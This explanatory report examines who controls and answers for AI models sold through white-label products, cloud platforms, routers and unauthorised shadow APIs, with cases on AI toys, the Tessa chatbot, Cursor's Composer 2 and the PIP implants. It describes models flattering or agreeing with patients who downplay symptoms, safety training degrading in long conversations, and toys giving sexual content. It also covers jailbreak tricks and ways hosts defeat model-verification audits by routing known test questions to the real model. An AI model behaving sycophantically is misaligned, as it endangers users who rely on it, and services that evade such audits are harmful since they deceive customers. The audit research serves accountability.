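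It is not entirely certain that a cap would hold up against a seller's claim for recourse in the EU. Under Article 12(2) of the directive, a manufacturer that builds another company's software into its product can waive its right of recourse by contract if the software company is a small enterprise. The European Parliament and Council included this rule to support innovation by small software companies. A seller could argue that a large laboratory cannot get the same protection, because the rule would otherwise not need to single out small companies. The laboratory could reply that Article 15 prohibits only limits on what the injured person can claim, and that a cap is not a complete waiver. The laboratory's reading seems somewhat more likely to be correct, because the directive generally leaves recourse to national law.

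Legislators could settle the matter by prohibiting such clauses, as the early version of New York's RAISE Act would have done.

In the triage case, the clinic group never agreed to the laboratory's API terms, because the contractor bought the access. If the group compensates the man, it can try to recover the laboratory's share of the compensation from the laboratory, and a liability cap in a contract the group didn't sign would not obviously prevent that. But if the contractor has promised to indemnify the laboratory against claims arising from the assistant, the laboratory can pass that cost on to the contractor, which may be the smallest company in the chain.

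## What can the seller of a white-labelled AI product actually control?

A contractor that has had to pay for one patient's heart attack will want to prevent another. It can usually fix faults in the parts of the product outside the model. But if the fault is a *disposition*, a tendency the model acquired in training, such as flattering or deceiving users, the contractor can mostly only limit the damage.

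### The seller's tools

The system prompt is the easiest tool to use, and it is enough to add a missing warning. The contractor can also use it to tell the model not to agree with patients who play down their symptoms, which may help. But nobody can tell from reading the instruction how often the model will follow it, especially twenty minutes into a conversation with a patient who keeps insisting he is fine.

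With *retrieval*, the product searches a collection of documents and passes the relevant ones to the model along with the user's question. If the clinics changed their advice on chest pain last month, retrieval can supply the new advice to a model trained last year. But even with the right guideline, the model can still agree with the man that he probably has indigestion.

Filters work best on things that a separate program can recognise in a single message, such as sexual content. They work badly when the harm depends on the facts of the case. "It is probably indigestion" is good advice for one patient and deadly for another. Deception is even harder to filter, because the filter would have to detect that a plausible statement was false.

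Even a good filter lets some bad answers through, and the risk grows with use. Pendley (2026), in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*, points out that children ask the same question repeatedly, sometimes in slightly different words. Suppose a filter has a 99% chance of blocking each bad answer from a toy, independently of the others. If a child's questions produce fifty bad answers, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

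Fine-tuning is the only one of the seller's tools that changes the model itself. The contractor could collect conversations in which patients play down their symptoms and train the model to contradict those patients. It would then have to check whether fine-tuning had accidentally damaged the model's safety training, as Williams and colleagues warn it can, but a small company would probably test only for the improvement it wanted. If the contractor fine-tunes through the laboratory's API, it can make only the changes the laboratory allows.

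The contractor needs testing to tell whether the other tools worked, though testing corrects nothing. Tests are worst at detecting rare faults. If the assistant gets through 300 realistic test conversations without a serious mistake, the contractor can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. At 100,000 conversations a year, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost a thousand serious mistakes.

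An AI system that works well in one place may not work well in another. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small vending machine business. The business did much better in Anthropic's offices with better models and more oversight, including a second AI agent acting as chief executive. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

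Logs can help the contractor work out what went wrong, if it kept the right ones. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often record the inputs and outputs of an AI service, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or settings behind a particular answer. With only those logs, the contractor could read what the assistant told the man with chest pain but couldn't tell whether the prompt, the guideline or the model was at fault.

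The contractor can also choose a different model or version. If it cannot train out flattery, it can switch to a model that flatters less. Switching replaces all the old model's dispositions, including the useful ones, with others the contractor has not tested. It also doesn't help the laboratory's other customers, who still have the old model.

### Toys that run on models for adults

AI toys provide some of the best public evidence on what a seller's configuration can achieve, because anyone can buy one and test it. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four chatbot toys for the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, and reported the results in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. One toy could not stay online long enough to test. They asked the other three about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence. For the mature topics, they used both short exchanges and conversations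 of ten minutes to an hour.

In short exchanges, all three toys tended to dodge questions about mature topics or refer the child to an adult, though a teddy bear called Kumma often gave some information first. They differed more in longer conversations. Curio's toy rocket, Grok, kept refusing. Kumma, which FoloToy sold for $99, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. It discussed sexual fetishes in detail and introduced some that the researchers had not mentioned. When the researchers switched Kumma to a Mistral model, it explained step by step how to light a match.

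A robot called Miko 3 avoided the problem in a cruder way. It usually did not retain earlier questions, so its conversations could not drift far. This might make it a less engaging companion, but keeping conversations short is useful for a seller that cannot change the model, because OpenAI has acknowledged that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The triage contractor could do the same, but its assistant might then lose important information, such as what a patient had said about his heart five minutes earlier.

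Grok and Kumma may have run on models from the same developer, since Grok's seller, Curio, lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data. If they did, the sellers' own choices probably explain much of the difference between the toys. But Curio does not clearly say which model it uses, and the toys gave different answers to the same question on different occasions. The researchers also pushed Kumma harder than most children would, so their tests show that it could fail badly but not how often it would in ordinary play.

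Common Sense Media (2026), which rates media and technology for families, found that every AI toy it tested had guardrails around sensitive topics, but 27% of the toys' outputs were inappropriate for children. The rate is probably lower in ordinary play, because testers look for problems. Even so, sellers' filters clearly leave a lot for the model's own training to handle.

### When the model changes after the tests

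When the laboratory replaces the model behind its API, the contractor's 300 test conversations become evidence about a model that patients no longer use. If the laboratory does not announce the change, the contractor won't know to test again. Even if the new model is safer on average, it may make the assistant worse, for instance because the contractor wrote its prompt to work around the old model's behavior.

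Some developers let customers stay on a dated version of a model, which delays the switch to a new one until the developer retires that version. It also delays any safety improvements in the new model. A seller without this option can rerun a fixed set of conversations every day and look for changes. That would catch a large change quickly, but it could easily miss a rare fault or one that nobody had thought to test for. Piernot notes that even an unchanged model can behave differently as its inputs and the software around it change.

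Pendley, a trial lawyer who works on children's safety online, wants a new safety evaluation whenever a toy's manufacturer switches AI providers, adds conversational abilities or changes its filters. The manufacturer would arrange and pay for it, with the AI supplier's cooperation. This would work well for changes the manufacturer makes itself, but someone would have to tell the manufacturer about the supplier's changes before it could have them evaluated.

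In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa on its website. The psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft had designed the content, and a company called Cass operated the software, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. NPR (2023) reported that Tessa originally gave only answers that people had written in advance, because its creators thought AI was not ready for people with eating disorders.

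In 2022, Cass added a feature that used generative AI to compose new answers. NEDA did not seem to know. When Motherboard asked about Tessa, a spokesperson for the charity described it as "a rule-based, guided conversation" that followed predetermined pathways, although this was no longer true.

Tessa went on to recommend weight loss, calorie counting and measuring body fat to people who had come to an eating disorder charity for help. NEDA at first dismissed an advocate's complaint and later deleted its statement, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023). The charity said it learned of the problem on a Monday night, and it had taken Tessa offline by Wednesday 31 May (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*). Removing the chatbot therefore took less than two days, but the change had gone unnoticed for at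 least five months.

Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, replied that nobody had told the charity about the changes and that it would not have approved them. Both could be right, since a contract can permit updates without requiring the supplier to announce each one. According to a Wall Street Journal report in the AI Incident Database, NEDA did not pay for the service, which probably left it with little bargaining power.

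Fixing Tessa required no alignment work, since Cass could presumably have gone back to the scripted answers. But the only thing NEDA could do by itself was take Tessa down, even though users knew it as NEDA's chatbot.

### A seller that did most of the training

Cursor, which makes software for programmers, had far more control over its product. In March 2026 it launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built it from Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published. Cursor confirmed the connection after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. In a 20 March statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had accessed Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI as part of an authorised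 commercial partnership.

Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 came from the base model. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot had used to train that model. This would be about nine times the European Commission's threshold for becoming the provider of a modified model, which is one third of the computing power used to train the original. Cursor released Composer 2.5, which used the same base, on 18 May 2026. Handy AI (2026), in *Model Drop*, puts Cursor's share of its computing power at 85%, which would be about 17 times the threshold.

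Cursor could therefore retrain the model to correct almost any fault it found. It was less able to find faults that came from Moonshot's training, because it had not done that training itself. Its customers were even less able to find them, because until Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, a business that had studied Kimi's weaknesses had no reason to look for them in Composer 2.

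Moonshot could enforce its licence, although it could not take back weights it had already published. BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* reports that the licence requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in revenue to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently. A Moonshot team found that Composer 2 split text exactly as Kimi did, and publicly questioned whether Cursor was complying with the licence. Cursor replied that it complied through its arrangement with partners such as Fireworks. Moonshot then congratulated Cursor, which seems to have ended the dispute.

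The licence clause let Moonshot demand credit, but the dispute did not concern safety. Cursor may not need Moonshot for long. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor has begun training new models from scratch.

### Usage policies and suspension

A developer that keeps its weights private has stronger control over its customers. To get access to the model, a seller must accept a *usage policy*, a set of rules on what it may do with the model. If the seller breaks the rules, the developer can suspend its access.

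PIRG published its report on FoloToy's AI teddy bear, Kumma, on 13 November 2025. The next day, PIRG announced that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating OpenAI's policies, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then suspended sales of all its products, Futurism reported.

FoloToy resumed selling its toys before the end of the month, after what it called "a full week of rigorous review", Landymore reported in *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market*. The company said it had strengthened its content moderation and added safety rules through its cloud system.

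It is unclear which model the bear then used. According to AFP, FoloToy said on its website that Kumma now ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. But Landymore found, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, that the web portal where customers choose a model for Kumma offered two versions of OpenAI's new GPT-5.1. When PIRG asked about this in 2026, OpenAI answered that FoloToy's access was still revoked. FoloToy may have been wrong about its own product or opened a new account under another name.

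Whatever FoloToy changed seems to have worked. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that when PIRG tested seven AI toys in November 2026, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones.

This kind of control arguably works better than legal duties. OpenAI acted within about a day of the report, without having to prove in court that the bear was defective, and FoloToy's location in Singapore made no difference. A suspension can also affect toys that have already been sold, unlike a ban on sales. Lawmakers were much slower. Senator Blackburn's office sent questions about FoloToy's products with a deadline of 25 February 2026, more than three months after OpenAI acted.

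But OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after a consumer group had told the public about Kumma, FoloToy's AI teddy bear. OpenAI told Fox Business that it monitors how customers use its models and enforces its rules (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*), but it has not said that its monitoring noticed Kumma earlier. A suspended seller can also move to another developer, which was especially easy for FoloToy because its customers could already switch Kumma to a Mistral model.

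OpenAI's policy requires its customers to "keep minors safe", so OpenAI could treat Kumma's answers as FoloToy's violation even though GPT-4o generated them. FoloToy deserved some of the blame, since it put a model for adults in a teddy bear. But if a model's safety training weakens in long conversations, suspending one toymaker leaves the same weakness in every other product that uses the model. A usage policy can therefore have a similar effect to an indemnity, because it makes the customer responsible for a fault that only the developer can train out.

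The threat of suspension may still make sellers more careful. Another toymaker, Alilo, advertised its plastic bunny as running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. After PIRG criticised the bunny in December 2025, Alilo said it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". In PIRG's 2026 tests the bunny again gave sexually explicit answers. FoloToy, which had lost its access to OpenAI's models and withdrawn all its toys, did much better. But two companies are not much evidence, and FoloToy may just have found a better model.

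### How well do developers vet their customers?

Suspension would matter less if developers screened their customers properly at the start. PIRG tested their screening by signing up for developer access. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and requested little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how PIRG intended to use its models and whether the product was for minors.

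PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the three as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so Anthropic's question did not prevent PIRG from building the chatbot. Google prohibits developers from using its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five AI toys online that were described as running on Gemini.

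PIRG, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI toys, tested only the first stage of vetting. OpenAI says it also runs classifiers, programs that look for harmful use, on its customers' traffic. These might catch a real toy with thousands of users even if they miss a trial chatbot with none. But weak checks at sign-up also make suspension less effective, because a suspended company may need only a new email address and another credit card to regain access.

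R.J. Cross, who led PIRG's research, suggests that a developer should at least have a list of every customer that wants to make a product for children. The list would cost very little, and the developer could use it to warn those customers before a model update and to test its models in the kinds of conversation children have. A similar list of medical products would help the triage contractor, whose single injured patient is unlikely to attract as much publicity as a teddy bear's foul language did.

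## What changes when a model is sold through a cloud platform or reseller?

A model developer can vet, warn or suspend a seller only if it knows who the seller is. When the seller buys the model from a reseller, the developer may never find out. The developer's legal position changes less. In the triage example, the laboratory would still be the model's provider under the AI Act if the contractor bought the model through a reseller.

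### Large cloud platforms

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many developers' models through its Bedrock service and runs the models itself. It keeps each developer's models in separate accounts that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. If the contractor bought the laboratory's model through Bedrock, AWS would process the patients' conversations and the laboratory would not see them.

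AWS also does the monitoring. For most of OpenAI's models, it keeps traffic for up to 30 days only if an automated classifier has flagged it as possible misuse. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all requests and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may read the flagged ones. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* also states that AWS may suspend a customer that breaks the applicable rules or ignores AWS's questions.

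The developer keeps some control through its agreement with AWS. Anthropic requires human review for those two Claude models, and according to AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock rejects requests from customers that have not agreed to it. Anthropic also decides which customers are eligible for an exemption. Anthropic can therefore set a rule that AWS enforces on customers whose conversations Anthropic never sees.

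Microsoft sells Claude too, through its Foundry platform, but divides the work with Anthropic differently. Microsoft provides the machines and handles logins and billing, while Anthropic runs the model and processes the data. InfoQ (2026) reports that automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's safety team. For many other outside models on Foundry, Microsoft hosts the model and processes the data itself, and the developer's accountability depends on the model's licence.

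According to IntuitionLabs, Anthropic's 30-day rule applies on every cloud, and only the company that processes the stored data differs. That difference matters to some customers. InfoQ quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow the use of Anthropic's models through Foundry because of how the platform handles data.

Neither cloud's monitoring would be likely to catch the triage assistant's mistake, because the classifiers flag customers who misuse the model, and a man asking about his chest pain is not misusing it. The laboratory would probably learn of the mistake only if the contractor or the clinic group reported it.

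### Routing services

A *routing service* such as OpenRouter lets a customer reach many hosts through one API. This is especially useful for models with published weights, because any company with enough computers can host them. *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 companies selling access to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in early October, less than three months after its release. Some sold a *quantised* version, which stores each weight with fewer digits. This makes the model cheaper to run but can change its answers.

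The host runs the weights and decides what to log. Moonshot sees none of the traffic and cannot cut off a customer. The host or the router can, but the customer can then switch to another host.

Routes can also be combined. Fireworks AI offers Kimi K3 to businesses on Microsoft's Foundry, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). If the triage assistant accessed Kimi K3 this way, a patient's complaint might have to pass through the clinic group, the contractor, Microsoft and Fireworks before reaching Moonshot.

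### Unauthorised resale

Some resellers sell access to a model without the developer's permission. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell access in certain countries, including China, and developers' terms prohibit customers from reselling their access keys. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these unauthorized services *shadow APIs*. It defines them as services that get around a developer's regional restrictions, sell access with their own keys or credits, and do not document where they send requests. The definition excludes cloud platforms and routers such as OpenRouter that disclose their routes.

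They found 17 such services by searching the code that accompanies research papers. Researchers had used them in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. People whose identities could not be verified ran 15 of the services, and four had closed by the time the study appeared, so an injured customer might have nobody to sue.

If a shadow API does send its requests to the real model, the developer sees only the reseller's account and cannot easily tell which requests come from a clinic and which from a student. The developer can suspend the reseller, but that cuts off every customer behind the account, including those who did nothing wrong.

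| Route | Who runs the weights | Who holds the logs | Who monitors misuse | Who can cut off a customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS, partly on Anthropic's conditions | AWS |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, on Microsoft's machines | Anthropic | Anthropic | Microsoft, through the account, and probably Anthropic |
| Published weights through a router | The host | The host, and possibly the router | The host or router, if anyone | The host or router |
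| Shadow API | Often unknown | The reseller, and the developer if requests reach it | The developer, at the level of the reseller's account | The reseller; the developer can cut off the reseller |

### Does the API serve the model it names?

A host can save money by quietly using a quantised version of the model or a cheaper model. The customer sees only the model's text and has to judge from that whether it got what it paid for. Asking the model its name doesn't help much, because the host can tell it in the system prompt to give a false one.

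Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for models with published weights. The auditor gives the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the two sets of answers. The comparison counts the positions at which two answers have the same character, and calculates

distance = (average matches within the host's answers) + (average matches within the trusted copy's answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two sets).

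If both sets of answers come from the same model, answers match across the sets about as well as within them, and the distance is close to zero. The auditor can estimate how large a distance chance alone would produce by shuffling the answers between the sets many times and recalculating the distance each time.

In simulations with 20 to 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected changes such as quantisation a median of 77.4% of the time. In summer 2024, the researchers used it to audit 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven services differed from the weights Meta had published, including all of Perplexity's and some of Amazon's.

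A software error could also make a host fail a test, so a failure does not prove that the host cheated. Some differences were large, though. On one task, Perplexity's version of a small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, which passed every test. The paper discloses this, and the code is public, so others can repeat the audit.

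A dishonest host can defeat this kind of test. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that the test did no better than chance if a host used a quantised model for only one request in five. They also trained programs to tell quantised models from the originals by their writing, but the programs were right only about half the time. A host can also recognise well-known test questions, send them to the real model and answer other requests with a cheaper one.

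Cai and colleagues think secure hardware is the most robust solution. A protected part of the chip can prove to the customer which model is running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, using the hardware reduced the machine's text output by less than 3%. But the host has to install the hardware and offer the proof, and hosts that misrepresent which model they run have the least reason to do so.

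### The shadow API audit

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on each of three of the 17 shadow APIs, for a total of 24 services. They sent carefully chosen questions and compared the answers with a database of known models' "fingerprints". Eleven of the 24 services (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised, and another three differed substantially from the official version. Two of the shadow APIs advertised GPT-5 but gave answers that matched GLM-4-9B, a small model with published weights, and one of these charged OpenAI's full price for GPT-5.

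The fingerprinting method had worked well in a trial where the researchers knew the right answers. It wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time, so it would have flagged about one of the 24 services if all had been honest. It flagged eleven. The exact identifications are less certain, because in four of the eleven cases the fingerprint matched a larger or newer model from the same developer than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini, and that substitution seems unlikely to save a reseller money.

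All three shadow APIs appeared to be serving the real Gemini 2.5 Flash. But on questions from American medical licensing exams, the model scored about 37% through the shadow APIs and almost 84% through Google, which is the most worrying result for a medical product. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers might have reduced the time the model spent reasoning. If so, a reseller can make a model much worse at medicine without replacing it.

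Safety results also changed, in both directions, when the researchers used known tricks to get the models to answer harmful requests. With one trick, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google but about 0.67 through the shadow APIs. With another, GPT-5 mini's score rose from 0.02 to 0.04 on one shadow API. Alignment research that relies on a shadow API may therefore describe a model that the named developer never made or that someone else has altered.

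Shadow APIs also complicate responsibility for accidents. Suppose the contractor buys access to the laboratory's model through a shadow API, and the assistant reassures a patient who is having a heart attack. The laboratory could reply that its model never received the question. Checking that claim would require the reseller's logs, and the reseller might be an anonymous individual who has since closed the service.

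Newer tests may make such audits more practical. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that flagged 78% of cases in which a host had substituted another model, but only 8% of cases in which it had slightly changed the randomness of the right one. The test also flagged 61% of changes in the right model's reasoning effort. Those flags would be false alarms for an auditor who only wants to detect substitution, but useful to a medical seller. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to account for hosts that mix models by estimating the share of requests sent to the substitute.

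### Moonshot's checks on other companies

A developer can check its hosts better than most customers can, because it has the original model and knows how it should behave. Moonshot AI has done this for several versions of Kimi. In November 2025, it sent 4,000 requests to each host and compared the responses with those from its own API. The requests tested *tool calls*, the instructions a model writes to operate other software. The triage assistant might use a tool call to book an appointment, and the booking could fail if the call had the wrong format.

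Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports that every tool call from Moonshot's own API was in the right format. With the Kimi K2 Thinking model, Fireworks also scored 100%, but five of the 11 outside hosts got the format wrong in more than a tenth of their tool calls. Google's cloud scored about 86% and Together about 85%. A host's score on one model also did not predict its score on another. DeepInfra, for example, scored 100% with an earlier Kimi model and 87% with K2 Thinking.

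Moonshot competes with these hosts, so it benefits when they do badly. But it has published half of the test requests, which lets a host check its own result. Many of the errors had innocent causes. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular program for hosting models, and had to debug the software around the model before tool calls worked properly.

In 2026 Moonshot expanded the project to six checks, including tests of mathematics, images and programming. It now gives hosts early access to new models and plans to keep a public ranking. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that the more companies host a model, "the less controllable the quality becomes". A public ranking might work well, because hosts compete for the same customers and can fix a software error in days.

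But none of the six checks tests whether the model is honest or refuses dangerous requests. A host could get a perfect score while running a version that flatters patients more than the original does. Moonshot could add such a check fairly easily, but it would still have no technical means of stopping a host that failed it.

### The cloud's shared responsibility model

Cloud companies divided responsibility with their customers long before they sold AI models. Under the *shared responsibility model*, the platform secures the buildings, machines and networks, and the customer secures its own use of them, for example by choosing who can log in. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* applies the same division to AI. AWS responds to incidents in Bedrock itself, while the customer controls the security measures it chooses to use.

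This split works reasonably well when each side can fix its own half, but it can still produce bad results if many customers make the same mistake. In 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to take data from customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data in the cloud. About 165 organisations may have been affected, including AT&T and Ticketmaster. Investigators found no sign that the criminals had broken into Snowflake's systems. They got into the accounts because the customers had not turned on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

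Under the shared responsibility model, this was the customers' fault. But the mistake was predictable, and Snowflake could do more about it than any customer could. Later in 2024, it made multi-factor authentication the default for people using newly created accounts, which protected customers who would never have read the security advice.

The triage contractor is worse off than Snowflake's customers, who could have turned on multi-factor authentication themselves, because Bedrock has no setting that stops a model from agreeing with patients. AWS describes three layers of protection on Bedrock, none of which the customer controls: the developer's safety training, the developer's usage policy and AWS's own abuse detection. AWS still tells customers that they are responsible for the content they generate with Bedrock, even though the harm may come from the model's training.

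### Banks and their technology suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. Under DORA, these companies remain fully responsible for meeting their legal obligations even if they run their systems on Amazon's or Google's machines. But EU authorities also supervise the most important technology suppliers directly.

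ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how the authorities chose the critical suppliers. They first collected the registers in which financial companies list their technology contracts, then considered how much the financial system depends on each supplier and how hard it would be to replace. On 18 November 2025, they designated 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* adds that the others include data centre operators and specialist financial technology firms.

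Each designated supplier has a Lead Overseer, one of the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets (RegTech Analyst, *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*). The overseer can demand information, inspect the supplier and recommend changes. It cannot force the supplier to follow a recommendation, but national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks stop using that supplier. Losing its European banking customers would probably hurt a cloud company more than a fine would.

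A bank can refuse a service it dislikes, as the Dutch bank refused Claude on Foundry, but it has little hope of inspecting Amazon properly. One overseer can inspect Amazon for all of its financial customers. The banks still have a reason to choose their suppliers carefully, because supervision of the supplier does not excuse them.

The registers might be the most useful part to copy. A register of the models inside medical products could help a health authority connect cases from different sellers, and China's filing numbers might do the same. The AI Act does not require clinic groups to keep such a register.

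DORA would do little for alignment because it is mainly meant to keep financial services running through technical failures and cyberattacks. An overseer might ask what happens when a model goes offline, but would have less reason to ask whether it tells customers what they want to hear. The first list of directly supervised providers also included Google and Microsoft, which develop models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that uses Claude through AWS therefore relies on a host that is directly supervised under DORA and a model developer that is not.

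### Government contractors

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, has proposed making the seller responsible by contract. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause released on 6 March, defined the "contractor" as the company that contracts directly with GSA. A company that sold the government a product built on another company's model would therefore have been responsible for meeting the contractor's duties itself.

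The duties covered where the AI came from, who owned the data and how the contractor managed changes to the system. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the clause would also have taken precedence over commercial licence terms, including terms the government had already accepted. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) warned that it might also apply to subcontractors and "service providers".

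The government could override its terms with a small contractor, but that would not by itself change the contractor's agreement with the model developer. The contractor might have promised to control changes to a model that the developer could update without asking. It would also have had to trust its reseller about where the model came from. A contractor that thought it was buying GPT-5 from one of the shadow APIs in Zhang and colleagues' study might have been supplying the government with a Chinese model.

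Industry objected strongly. GSA delayed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April (GovWin IQ, *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). On 17 June, GSA proposed a substantially revised version that covers only large language models and focuses more on protecting data. The prime contractor still bears the duties, whether it provides a model to the government or uses one to do the work, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes the revised obligations as substantial. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, responded on 3 August with *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

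If GSA adopts a clause like this, it could work better than the same demand from a private customer. Hundreds of contractors would need the same promises from a few model developers, and a developer that refused would lose federal business through all of them. The government's buying power would then secure promises that the triage contractor can't get on its own. A developer could also sell to the government directly, which would make it the contractor and leave it owing the duties for a model it can change.

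## What happened when medical devices were sold by companies that did not make them?

Until 2017, a British company could sell another company's medical device under its own brand without holding the full technical file. Regulators called this *own-brand labelling*. The company became the legal manufacturer by putting its name on the device, but it relied on the certificate the original maker had already obtained. MHRA's *Virtual Manufacturing replaces Own Brand Labelling for medical device manufacturers* (2017) confirms that the UK had accepted a summary of the file instead.

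There was a reasonable case for letting the seller rely on the maker's assessment. The two devices were identical, so a second full assessment would mostly have repeated the first, and the maker did not have to give its designs to a possible competitor. But if the first assessment was wrong, every company that relied on it repeated the error, and none of them had the documents needed to discover it.

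### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that made silicone breast implants. To sell them in the EU, it needed a certificate from a *notified body*, an organisation that a government designates to assess products. PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland in 1997. TÜV examined the design file and approved PIP's quality system.

The file described a filling called NuSil, but PIP filled implants with unauthorised industrial silicone (Bobek, *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek*, 2020). According to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023), PIP gave the auditors detailed paperwork about the approved gel and hid evidence of the industrial silicone. TÜV never tested an implant, and says the rules required it to certify only the quality system. It announced all its inspections in advance (Court of Justice of the European Union, *TUV Rheinland LGA Products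 and Allianz IARD*, 2020). French health inspectors discovered the industrial silicone in March 2010.

Auditors could have found a clue much earlier. PIP had bought too little of the approved gel to fill the implants it was making, and in 2004 it bought none. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), pointed out that these figures were in accounts the auditors could consult.

About 400,000 women worldwide received the implants, which reportedly ruptured more often than other brands, according to the European Commission (2013). France's medicines and devices agency, ANSM (2013), estimated that 30,000 of the women were in France. By the end of 2012, it knew of 14,990 women whose implants had been removed and 5,048 with at least one failed implant. It thought the true number of removals might be higher, because people often do not report problems with devices.

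### The same implants under another name

Some of these women did not know that they had PIP implants. The Dutch company Rofil Medical bought implants from PIP, packaged them, added a leaflet and sold them as "M-Implants". Reuters' *PIP implants sold to Dutch firm under new name* reports a Dutch health official's estimate that about 1,000 women in the Netherlands had them. Rofil also sold them in Belgium, Poland and the Czech Republic. *Cosmetic surgery tourists in breast implant risk*, from the British Association of Aesthetic Plastic Surgeons (BAAPS), warned patients who had gone abroad for cheaper operations and never suspected that their implants were made by PIP.

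Selling the implants under a second name made safety warnings harder to follow. A woman who read that PIP implants were dangerous could check her records, find "M-Implant" and conclude she was safe. A Brazilian safety alert in a database run by ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, had to list the PIP and Rofil implants separately because each had its own registration number. Cursor's customers had a similar problem until Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi.

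Rofil is an imperfect example of own-brand labelling because it is unclear whether it had become the legal manufacturer. The Dutch lawyer Timmermans describes it as the importer in *Contractuele aansprakelijkheid voor medische hulpzaken* (2014). Either way, patients saw Rofil's brand on a product whose contents PIP controlled.

### Who paid the patients?

PIP became insolvent in 2010, so patients could recover little or nothing from it. A French court sentenced its founder to four years in prison.

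Several insurers refused to cover PIP, and it had insurance only because a French authority ordered one of them, a predecessor of Allianz, to cover it in 2005. Insurers can discipline a careless manufacturer by refusing to cover it, but their refusals did not keep PIP off the market. The policy paid at most €10 million a year, which would have been about €333 for each of the 30,000 women in France with PIP implants.

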